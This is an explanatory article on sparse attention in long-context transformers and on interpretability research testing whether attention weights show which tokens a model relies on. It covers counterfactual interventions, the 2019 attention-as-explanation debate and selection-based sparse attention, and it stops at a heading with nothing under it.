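# Sparse attention in long-context transformers: testing which tokens a model relies on

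## Attention, sparsity and counterfactual tests

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, use attention to draw on earlier text when predicting the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). In the original, dense form of attention, the model can use every earlier token when it processes each new one. This takes a lot of computation in long documents, so many recent models use only a selected part of the context at each step. This is called sparse attention, although the term has several meanings.

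For each token that a transformer processes, every attention head produces a list of weights, one per earlier token. A model with sparse attention also produces a list of the passages it kept. Users often want to know which sentence of a 200-page contract led to an answer such as "ninety days", and both lists seem to show this. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and suggested in passing that attention might make such models easier to interpret. An experimenter can test this suggestion by changing a word in the contract, or cutting the model's access to one paragraph, while holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers call such a test a counterfactual intervention.

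### One attention head

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original design). An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including it. In other words, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The head then turns these scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

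sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here q is the query of the current token, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, d is the number of entries in a query or key, and o is the head's output. The variance of the dot product of two random vectors grows with d, and dividing by √d offsets this growth. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the gradients too small for the network to learn well.

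The middle line is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to 1. It uses exponentials, so a modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight (a lead of 2.3 points gives about ten times the weight). Because the total is fixed, each weight depends on all the other tokens in view. Removing one token raises the weights of the rest, even though their scores stay the same.

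An attention head computes its weights from the query and keys, but its output is a weighted sum of the value vectors. A weight of 0.70 means only that the head multiplies that token's value vector by 0.70 before adding it to the other weighted values. The vector itself can be large or small, and it can push the model towards one answer, another, or neither.

### Heads, layers and the KV cache

Each layer runs many attention heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight, each with queries and keys of 64 entries, and combined their outputs with another learned matrix. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to their input (a residual connection), so a token's vector accumulates the outputs of successive layers. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves. *GLM-5* (2026),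 a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a model of the same name with 80 layers.

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but they are harder to interpret in later layers because the vector at a position no longer represents only the token there. In the first layer, the vector at the word "ninety" represents that word. By layer thirty, it also holds information that earlier layers copied from the preceding text, and the vector at a later token, perhaps the full stop at the end of the sentence, may hold a copy of "ninety". A head in layer thirty that attends to the full stop could therefore be picking up the number.

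After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities for the next token.

The model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time, and each new token attends to earlier ones. Because tokens don't attend to later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the model stores them for every layer and head in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache doesn't hold attention weights, which the model computes afresh for each new query.

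### Why long contexts make selection attractive

A dense attention head compares each token of a prompt with itself and everything before it, which takes n(n+1)/2 comparisons for n tokens. That is about half a million for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 8.2 billion for one of 128,000. Decoding needs only one row of comparisons per new token, but each time the model must load the whole key-value cache from memory, and the cache grows with every token. This loading dominates the running time of decoding, according to *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025). *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical estimate that attention takes 70 to 80% of total latency when a model decodes with 64,000 tokens of context.

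If most of those reads contribute nothing, skipping them saves time without reducing quality. That condition may not hold, and assessing it requires knowing which kind of sparse attention is meant.

### Three meanings of sparse attention

"Sparse attention" sometimes refers to a pattern that arises in ordinary dense models, where a few tokens often take most of the attention and thousands share the rest. These weights are not strictly sparse, because softmax never gives a weight of zero. The concentration can also be weaker than the term suggests. Yuan and colleagues cite a measurement by Chen and colleagues in which the top 20% of attention covered only 70% of the total.

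Sparse attention can also mean selection that engineers impose on a finished model. They leave the trained parameters alone and change the computation so that each query reads only a subset of the earlier tokens. Nawrot and colleagues measure sparsity as the fraction of query–key pairs that the model does not compute. They compared six such methods at sparsities of up to 0.95 on models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, and found that a larger model with selection beat a smaller dense one using the same amount of compute. Some of these methods permanently evict entries from the KV cache, so an evicted token is unavailable even if it becomes relevant later. Others keep the full cache and load a few pages of it for each new token. For selectors that discard blocks or cached tokens, the compression ratio c is the fraction discarded.

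In the third usage, developers train a model to work with selection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the company DeepSeek-AI, describes a small scoring network, the "lightning indexer", which rates every earlier token against the current query. The model then runs ordinary attention over the 2,048 tokens with the highest ratings, about 1.6% of a 128,000-token context. For a context of L tokens and k selected ones, this reduces the main attention's computation from the order of L² to the order of Lk. The indexer still compares every pair, but with much less computation. GLM-5 uses the same mechanism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that merges cache entries and then selects among the merged ones, so the smallest thing a query can select already mixes several tokens. According to the report, at one million tokens the larger version of V4 needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token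 and 10% of its cache.

Other designs select blocks, runs of consecutive tokens that the model keeps or drops whole. Native Sparse Attention (NSA) does this from the start of training, and Yuan and colleagues tested it on a model with 27 billion parameters. NSA-8B, which appears in later experiments, is a separate, smaller model. In *InfLLM-V2*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) start from a dense model and reuse its parameters, an approach they also used in the released model MiniCPM4.1. They report that the method runs four times as fast as dense attention and keeps 98.1% of its performance on long-context understanding. Reusing the parameters also helps with experiments, because one configuration flag switches such a model between sparse and dense attention on identical weights, as Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Lost in a Few Heads*.

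Zhang and Chen also describe what a block selector does for a single query. The query always reads a forced set of blocks: the initial block, a local window and the query's own block. The selector scores each remaining block from a summary that takes little compute, then adds the K highest-scoring ones. The summary can fail in ways discussed later. The budget is the size of the forced set plus K, and the visible blocks are the route for that query. Attention within the route is exact, with the softmax taken over only the kept keys.

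DeepSeek-AI trained the indexer only to match the model's own attention weights, summed over heads. At best, then, the indexer predicts which tokens the model would attend to. Selecting tokens this way works only if those tokens are also the ones that affect the output, or if the model adapts to the selection during the joint training that follows.

There is some evidence that models can adapt to sparse attention. In an experiment on GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model than GLM-5, the GLM-5 developers first trained only the indexer and froze the rest of the model. The score on RULER, a mostly synthetic test of long-context skills, fell from 79.21 to 71.35 at 128,000 tokens. After joint training on 150 billion tokens, the sparse model was only 0.35 points behind the dense one. So some of what the selector dropped did matter to the unadapted model, and training adapted the model to do without it.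 The developers therefore go too far when they conclude that 90% of attention entries in long contexts are redundant because DeepSeek's sparse model matched its dense predecessor on benchmarks. Matching averages can also hide gains on some tests and losses on others. With selection, the GLM-5 base model scored 6.3 points higher than its dense counterpart on one long-context question-answering test (SQuAD) and 3.3 points lower on another (HotpotQA).

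### Reliance, and four ways to test it

Here, a model relies on a token to the extent that its output changes when an experimenter changes that token. Scoring answers only as right or wrong can miss small changes, so this section uses the answer margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. This equals the difference in their log-probabilities, because the final softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. Reliance on a token is the margin on the original prompt minus the margin after the token is changed. Sign conventions vary. *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the right answer's logit from the wrong one's, and defines the influence of a block as the margin with the block admitted minus the margin with it excluded.

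The most direct test is to edit the text, for example by replacing "ninety" with "sixty" in the contract or deleting the word, and run the model again. This measures the word's effect on the answer through all heads and layers. However, the edited text may be unnatural. Deleting a word shifts every later token by one position and leaves the sentence incomplete, and the model may respond to the gap. Swapping in a word of the same kind and length avoids most of these problems, but it is a narrower test. The result depends on which word is swapped in, because reliance on a token is always relative to some alternative.

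Blocking an attention edge stops one token from attending to another, in one or more heads, without changing the text. The usual method is to set the score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which is also how Vaswani and colleagues stop tokens from attending to later ones. The softmax then redistributes the blocked token's weight among the remaining tokens, so the measured change combines the effect of removing one input with the effect of amplifying the others. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged, but the weights then add up to less than 1, which never happens in normal operation.

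An experimenter can also disable a whole head by replacing its output with zeros, or with the head's average output over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this method and its pitfalls. Zeros can put later layers into states that never occur in normal use. Averages are less disruptive but still fit unusual prompts poorly. Compensation is harder to deal with, because later layers respond to the altered vector and some heads, known as backup heads, become active only when another head stops working. If the output hardly changes, the disabled head may have been inactive, or other parts of the model may have compensated for its loss.

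Sparse models allow one more intervention: overriding the selector to force a route. The prompt stays the same, and only the set of visible blocks changes. Of the interventions, this most directly tests whether the selector picked the right text. Renormalisation still applies, since the softmax spreads the weight over whatever blocks are visible. If the budget is also fixed, adding one block means removing another, so the result reflects both changes. Ren and colleagues handle this by recording the model's own route and then adding one test block at a time, with a neutral block as the control, so that the routes they compare are equally long.

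### A head with three tokens

A small example with invented numbers shows how much a token's attention weight can differ from the model's reliance on that token. Suppose a single head attends to three earlier tokens of the contract: a line break, the word "period" and the word "ninety". The margin is the logit of "ninety" minus the logit of "sixty". A token's value contribution is how much its value vector would raise the margin if its weight were 1.

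| Token read | Score | Weight | Value contribution | Weight × value | Margin with this token blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| line break | 2.64 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.50 |
| "period" | 1.61 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| "ninety" | 0.00 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The three products add up to a margin of 0.52, and "ninety", the least attended token, supplies 0.40 of it. Someone who read only the weights would put the line break first. (Real models do give large weights to tokens with little content, often the first tokens of a prompt. Researchers call these attention sinks.)

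The exponentials of the three scores are 14, 5 and 1. Blocking the line break, the most attended token, removes the 14. The remaining weights become 5/6 and 1/6, and the margin nearly triples to 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 8.0 = 1.5. The margin rises because the weight on "ninety" goes from 0.05 to 0.17, not because the line break had favored "sixty"; its own contribution to the margin was slightly positive. If the experimenter instead zeroes the line break's weight and leaves the others as they were, the margin drops by that contribution, 0.07, to 0.45.

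Blocking a token with weight a and value contribution v changes the head's margin M by a(M − v)/(1 − a). M is the weighted average of the value contributions, so blocking a token raises the margin whenever its contribution is below that average. The factor a/(1 − a) makes the change large for heavily attended tokens, so a big effect from blocking one of them is partly due to the softmax. The weights also shift when a selector discards blocks, as Ren and colleagues point out, so weights from a sparse model are hard to compare directly with weights from a dense one.

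A selector that kept the two tokens with the most attention would drop "ninety" and leave a margin of 0.13, even though it ranked the tokens correctly by attention. Zhang and Chen likewise do not treat their own reference method, which keeps the blocks with the greatest true attention mass, as an upper limit on accuracy.

The example simplifies by treating the head's output as adding directly to the logits. In a real model, later layers transform that output and may amplify or cancel it.

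### Faithful and plausible, sufficient and necessary

An explanation of a model's answer is faithful if it names what the output depended on, and plausible if it looks right to people. Kadem and Zheng stress that the two are independent. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France while an attention head puts most of its weight on a sentence in the prompt that names Paris. Highlighting that sentence gives a plausible explanation. But if the model still answers "Paris" after someone edits the sentence to name Lyon, the explanation was not faithful, and the model presumably learned the fact in training. An answer could also depend on a full stop that carries a copy of the preceding sentence, in which case the faithful explanation would look implausible to readers. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights count as faithful explanations.

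Faithfulness has two parts that need separate tests. A set of tokens is sufficient if keeping only those tokens preserves the output, and necessary if removing them changes it. Suppose that in the example above the rest of the model contributes −0.30 to the margin. With all three tokens, the margin is 0.22 and the model answers "ninety". With only the line break and "period", the margin falls to −0.17 and the answer flips to "sixty". So "ninety" is necessary, and the other two tokens are not sufficient even though they hold 95% of the attention mass. With only "ninety", its weight becomes 1 and the margin rises to 7.7, 35 times the original. The answer stays the same, so "ninety" is sufficient if "preserves the output" refers to the answer, but not if it refers to the margin. An experimenter has to decide beforehand which meaning to use.

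When information is repeated, a passage can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. If a contract states the notice period twice, deleting either statement may not change the model's answer. Each statement is then sufficient but not necessary, and a test that removes one passage at a time would show no reliance on either. Kadem and Zheng note that attention heads can duplicate one another in the same way, and that ablation studies mostly test necessity. When a question requires combining two facts from different pages, both passages are necessary and neither is sufficient.

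A sparse model that matches its dense version on a benchmark has passed something like a sufficiency test, averaged over many prompts. The blocks it read contained enough information for it to answer as well as the dense version. This doesn't show whether the model needed any particular block. InfLLM-V2, for example, reads the opening blocks of the context for every query, regardless of the question.

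## Changing attention weights and watching the output

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output took shape in 2019, in experiments on text classifiers, which are much simpler than language models. In these classifiers, an encoder turns each word of a document into a vector (its hidden state), a single attention layer assigns each hidden state a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted average into a label such as "negative review". The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can carry information from anywhere in the document. Because each document has only one set of weights, an experimenter can overwrite them, keep the hidden states fixed, and see whether the label changes.

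### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should change the prediction. They tested this on sentiment, topic and medical classification, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Average document length ranged from 8 tokens in a set of toy questions to 2,188 in a set of hospital discharge summaries.

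Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance by the gradient (how fast the output changes as the word's input changes, holding the attention weights fixed) and by leave-one-out (how far the output moves when the word is missing). They compared these measures with attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, attention weights and gradients had a mean τ of 0.37. On newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. An encoder that processed each word without its neighbors gave about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words are ranked in arbitrary order, which can lower τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was much stronger.

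They then shuffled each document's attention weights 100 times and took the median change in the output, which for a two-label classifier is the change in the predicted probability. For many documents the output hardly changed, even when one word had held a large share of the weight. For example, the model scored one negative film review at 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive, and shuffling changed that score by a median of 0.006.

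Jain and Wallace also ran an optimizer on each document to find adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many documents the optimizer came close to that maximum. In the film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", as in "what a waste of time". The adversarial weights were concentrated on "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the score, so a heatmap highlighting either one is misleading.

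The algebra of these classifiers shows why such weights are easy to find. Before the last squashing function, a two-label classifier computes

z = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + aₙzₙ

where aₜ is the weight on hidden state t and zₜ is the score that the final layer would give that hidden state alone. Any weights with the same average z give exactly the same prediction. An IMDb review has 179 tokens on average, so there are 179 weights to choose and only two conditions to meet: they must add up to 1 and keep z where it was. That leaves 177 dimensions to move in. If the BiLSTM has also spread the verdict across most of the hidden states, the zₜ are nearly equal and almost any weights will do. Insensitivity to shuffling is therefore partly a fact about the hidden states, which hold the same information many times over.

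The main exception was discharge summaries that the model labeled as diabetic. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that left them nearly unchanged. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words, when present, reveal the diagnosis. For summaries without the diagnosis, the weights could be changed with as little effect on the prediction as elsewhere.

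### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. They set the chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran only the final layer. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. This is the blocking intervention from the contract example, where the arithmetic makes large effects more likely for heavily weighted items.

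Their datasets were Yahoo Answers questions, sorted into ten topics, and IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, sorted into five or ten ratings. Some of their models combined words into sentences and then applied a final attention layer to the sentences, usually ten or fewer. Others applied attention directly to all the words, often hundreds.

In the sentence models with recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith compared removing the highest-weighted sentence with removing a random one. For 84 to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label. When only one removal changed it, that was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information. But even when the top weight exceeded the random sentence's weight by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect on the output probabilities. One likely reason is redundancy.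 A question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so removing any one of them may not change the prediction. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising because the documents had so few sentences.

They next removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the predicted label flipped. If attention ranks items by importance, this should take few removals, and no other ranking should do it faster. They compared attention with a random order, with the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually beat the random order. But in all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking flipped the label first at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of them, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of the documents.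 In the word-level models with recurrent encoders, a large fraction of the words often had to be removed before the label changed, which makes the list of "important words" too long to explain much.

Serrano and Smith also varied how much surrounding text the encoder mixed into each word's vector. With convolutional encoders, which mix each word only with the two on either side, the word-level models changed their labels after far fewer removals than with recurrent encoders. With no encoder, they needed even fewer removals, and attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. So the weights were a better guide to what the model relied on when each vector represented only one word.

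These tests covered only the final attention layer, and none of the models had the many parallel heads of a transformer. The flip test also requires a small set of labels. A language model chooses from a whole vocabulary, and Serrano and Smith note that almost anything might change its choice. A flip would therefore be too coarse a signal, a problem the answer margin avoids.

### What the reply rejected

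Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected two assumptions behind the experiment with replaced attention weights.

One assumption behind Jain and Wallace's test was that attention weights can vary independently of the rest of the model. In a trained classifier, a component computes the weights from the hidden states and is trained with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace cut that link and chose new weights for each document separately. They did not show that any single model would produce such weights across a dataset, and they acknowledged that the trained attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

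The other assumption was that an explanation must be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention provides an explanation of a prediction, but not necessarily the only one. In the contract that states its notice period twice, a head could move its weight from one statement to the other and the answer would still be "ninety", yet the original weight was on a sentence that did contain the answer. Even the weight on "was" in the film review is less absurd than it looks, because the BiLSTM reads backwards as well as forwards, so the hidden state at an early "was" may include information from the later "waste".

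Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked how much variation is normal, and devised four tests using the same kind of BiLSTM on six of the two-label tasks. They first trained classifiers with uniform weights, in which every word counts equally. On two news datasets, these did almost as well as classifiers with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964 on AG News, measured by F1, a score that combines precision and recall). Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because a model that does not need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains its predictions. One of the two contains the baseball and hockey posts, so Jain and Wallace's low correlation on those posts is weaker evidence.

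They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were similar from run to run on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but varied widely on diabetes summaries without the diagnosis. Adversarial weights that differ from the originals are therefore less surprising on those summaries.

Another test used a simple network that scored each word without seeing its neighbors, then combined the scores using weights supplied from outside. If the BiLSTM's attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table shows F1 scores for the original BiLSTMs and for the word-by-word network.

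| Dataset | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Word network, uniform | Word network, own weights | Word network, BiLSTM's weights | Word network, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
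| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

With the BiLSTM's attention weights, the word network did better than with weights it learned itself, and it beat a full BiLSTM with uniform weights on all four datasets. The BiLSTM's weights evidently pick out useful words.

The last column comes from their fourth test, in which they trained an entire adversarial model. Its objective rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions and for moving its attention weights away from the original's. A single set of parameters had to do this for every document, which removes the freedom that Wiegreffe and Pinter had criticized. Such models exist. On all four datasets they matched the original F1 scores while their weights lay at an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 from the originals, out of a possible 0.69. So Jain and Wallace were right that quite different weights can accompany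 the same predictions. But the trained models paid a larger price in changed predictions for each step away from the original weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration. (SST was again an exception, with weights that could move almost freely.)

The word network performed poorly on three datasets when the adversary's weights guided it, and on SST and IMDb it did worse than with uniform weights. On anemia, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original weights, the network did as well with the adversary's weights as with the originals.

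This answers the objection that the original weights are uninformative. Two sets of weights can support the same prediction in one model while only one of them is useful to another model. The result doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own output depended on the words it weighted highly. The BiLSTM had processed the whole document before assigning weights, so the weights can pass some information about its prediction to the word network. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't claim faithfulness either. For them, whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful. They add that anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction should be cautious, given the adversarial models.

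Later work has not settled whether attention weights explain a model's output. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubted that the trained adversary is easy to interpret, because it has to copy even the original model's mistakes, and because a large distance between weights does not show whether the new ones are worse explanations or equally good ones. They attributed the problem to the training task, which gives a classifier no reason to keep each hidden state close to its word. They added training objectives that do, such as predicting masked words, and reported that attention then becomes a more credible explanation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, raised a different problem, which is that attention weights are never negative, so an input with a high weight can lower the model's confidence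 in its answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a theoretical study, finds no definitive support for either side. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, have since argued that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken and that a reduced form of the attention matrix has a causal role.

### Making the weights sparse

Sparse weights might be easier to interpret than weights spread over hundreds of words, because a head that gives most words a weight of exactly zero would seem to rely on only a few. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* on three of the same two-label tasks (IMDb reviews, SST sentences, and the baseball and hockey posts). They used BiLSTMs and small transformers with two layers and one head per layer. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which picks the valid set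 of weights closest to the raw scores and often sets some of them to exactly zero. A variant, sparsegen, has a parameter λ, and higher values give sparser weights.

They first asked whether a hidden state represents its own word. For each hidden state they computed a gradient for every input word, which measures how strongly that word affects the size of the hidden state. Dividing each by the total gives shares p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1. The normalized entropy of these shares is

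H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

Dividing the entropy by log n, its largest possible value, puts documents of different lengths on the same scale. The result, H, is 0 if a single word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same influence. In a text of n words, H is the value that n^H equally influential words would produce if the rest had no influence. For example, H = 0.72 in a 179-word review is equivalent to about 42 equally influential words.

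That value is the mean for the sparse BiLSTM on IMDb; the softmax version's mean was 0.71. Across all models and tasks, the means ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, and sparse attention lowered them slightly in most cases. Even 0.46, for the sparse transformer on the newsgroup posts, corresponds to about nine equally influential words in a post of average length. A weight on a hidden state is therefore a weight on a mixture of inputs, so an attention layer can select three hidden states out of 179 and still depend on most of the review. Meister and colleagues give this mixing as the reason sparse weights fail to identify inputs.

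Meister and colleagues found that sparsemax raised the BiLSTM's mean τ between attention weights and the gradient importance of hidden states from around 0.78 to about 0.98, which makes sparse attention a very good guide to which internal vectors mattered. But the transformer's τ between attention weights and the importance of the input words fell on all three tasks, most sharply on IMDb, from 0.67 to 0.44. They concluded that sparsity may weaken the case for attention as an explanation, and suggested that a model under pressure to use few hidden states spreads its information differently among them.

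The evidence for actual harm is mixed. The BiLSTM's τ on SST rose from 0.25 to 0.45 with sparsemax, and when Meister and colleagues measured importance by leaving words out, most of the figures barely moved or rose. Their account of the entropy of the inputs' influence on the final prediction is also inconsistent. They write that this entropy rises as attention becomes sparser, but they report negative correlations between it and λ, from −0.41 to −0.94, which by their definition of λ means that it falls. It is safer to conclude only that the entropy stayed high in every setting and that sparse weights did not yield a short list of influential words.

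### A bias towards function tokens

None of these experiments used a model that generates text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested four such models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), OPT-1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA-3.2. They hypothesized that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) form a relay chain, each gathering context and passing it forward. If so, a model that attends more to these tokens should retain distant context better.

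Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a bias to the attention scores before the softmax. With sⱼ as the ordinary score of token j, the new weight is

a′ⱼ = exp(sⱼ + B(j)) / (exp(s₁ + B(1)) + … + exp(sₙ + B(n)))

where B(j) = δ if token j is a function token and 0 otherwise. They applied the same bias in every layer and head, with values of δ up to 2. At δ = 2, the exponential for each function token grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, but the total in the denominator grows too. In a head where function tokens already hold 80% of the attention mass, their share rises to 97%, an increase of only a fifth. In a head where they hold 10%, it rises to 45%.

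Dangal and Shakya first checked that the bias had worked. At a distance of five tokens, mean attention to function tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). But GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B did not improve significantly at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points. They concluded that the content of function tokens' hidden states matters much more than the amount of attention the tokens receive.

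This would be a useful result for language models, because the intervention changes the weights inside a working transformer and the experimenters measured the shift. But several things limit it:

- The texts were at most 512 tokens long, and the distances tested were no more than about 100 tokens.
- Dangal and Shakya verified the shift only at distance five, and at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of effect matters most, the softmax may have absorbed the bias. They give no figure for GPT-2 at all.
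- The two LLaMA models had two random seeds each, against ten for GPT-2 and five for OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya themselves treat the harm to LLaMA-3B as preliminary.
- The baseline figure for OPT-1.3B matches its mean attention to any token five positions back, to the four decimals given, so the check may not have isolated function tokens.

Dangal and Shakya report the effects in points of "degradation" but do not define the term separately for this experiment. Their only formal definition is the percentage by which mean attention falls with distance, though they also use the word for damage to predictions. If they used the attention measure here, the null result applies only to the attention weights and does not show whether the models' predictions changed.

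Dangal and Shakya did measure predictions in another experiment, where inserting commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage than inserting random tokens at random places. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the target word's probability fell by 0.007 with the commas and by 0.029 with the random tokens. They explain the contrast with the bias by noting that a new comma adds a hidden state, which the model computes from the preceding text, while the bias only changes how strongly later tokens attend to existing hidden states. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison between commas and random tokens mixes the kind of token with its position, since only the commas were deliberately placed at likely clause boundaries.

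Dangal and Shakya also argue that a model's rate of attention decline does not predict how well it retrieves facts, but their data suggest that it does. Their test hid a fact among three similar ones and asked whether the model ranked the right name above the others. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B, and the success rates were 10%, 58.5% and 84%, respectively. They call this the opposite of what the rate of decline would predict, but the models that lost less attention did better. A comparison of three models with different designs cannot show whether the decline caused the failures.

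### From short texts to long contexts

Some of these results follow from arithmetic alone and hold at any length. If a transformer head has value vectors with 64 entries, new weights must satisfy 64 equations and add up to 1 to leave its output unchanged. With n tokens in view, the weights can shift slightly in at least n − 65 dimensions with no effect. At 128,000 tokens, that is at least 127,935 of the 128,000 dimensions. Finding alternative weights that give the same output is therefore even weaker evidence in a long context than in a film review. Tests such as shuffling or removing weights remain informative, because they don't search for a change that leaves the output the same.

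Large language models should also mix their inputs, since they have dozens of layers in which to do so. The extent of the mixing is less certain, because a transformer's residual connections help each position retain its own token. Tutek and Šnajder tried a residual connection as one remedy for mixing in BiLSTMs.

Results from sentiment classification may understate how much attention weights matter for long-context questions whose answer sits in a single passage. Film reviews repeat their verdict, so no single sentence is necessary, but a question about one clause in a 200-page contract can be answered from only one place. The closest cases in the classifier experiments are the diabetic summaries, where shuffling the weights did change the prediction. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in Jain and Wallace's data, shuffling also had little effect on question answering over CNN articles.

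The longest texts in these intervention tests, the discharge summaries, averaged about 2,000 tokens, and the models that read them had a single attention layer. None of the tests shuffled or removed weights in a many-layered model at 100,000 tokens, and none of the models had a selector. *Attention Flows* (2026) comes closer in length but is observational. It had Qwen 3.5 9B summarize whole novels and compared the model's attention to each chapter with the chapter that each summary sentence described. The correlation was positive but weak (R = 0.32). Without an intervention, this result cannot show whether attention to the other chapters affected the summaries.

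Some systems save memory by evicting tokens from the KV cache when those tokens have received little attention. Based on their results, Dangal and Shakya also warn that such systems could discard tokens whose hidden states still matter. They did not test any eviction method.

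## Removing the tokens that get little attention

Systems that evict tokens with little attention are based on a simple experiment. An engineer ranks the earlier tokens by attention weight, drops the lowest and reruns a benchmark. If the scores don't fall, the model evidently performs as well on that benchmark without the dropped tokens. This result doesn't show that the remaining tokens were the relevant ones.

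### How few keys hold most of the weight

Synk, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference*, extended this experiment to a million tokens. They first measured how concentrated attention is by running Llama-3-8B on 50 samples of 4,000 tokens, pieced together from snippets of Wikipedia articles, and counting how many keys each head needed to reach 75% of its attention mass at the last token. A small number of keys was enough, especially in the deeper layers.

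Synk and colleagues then told the model to copy the one article on a given topic. The attention score per token, averaged over all heads and layers, was higher inside that article than inside the others. A copying task should produce this pattern, because the model has to read the article to copy it. But they did not edit the article or block attention to it, so the averages do not show which of its tokens the copy depended on.

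To test whether low-scoring keys matter, Synk and colleagues let each head read only the k keys with the highest scores for the current query. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of tests of knowledge and common sense with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, three Llama models stopped improving by k = 15, and the newer ones by k = 10. A version of Llama-3-8B trained for very long contexts found a needle anywhere in a million tokens with k = 10, and even with k = 1. StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, found the needle only when it was among those tokens. Synk and colleagues concluded that attention scores are a "reliable indicator" of which keys and values are most critical.

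### What stable accuracy can show

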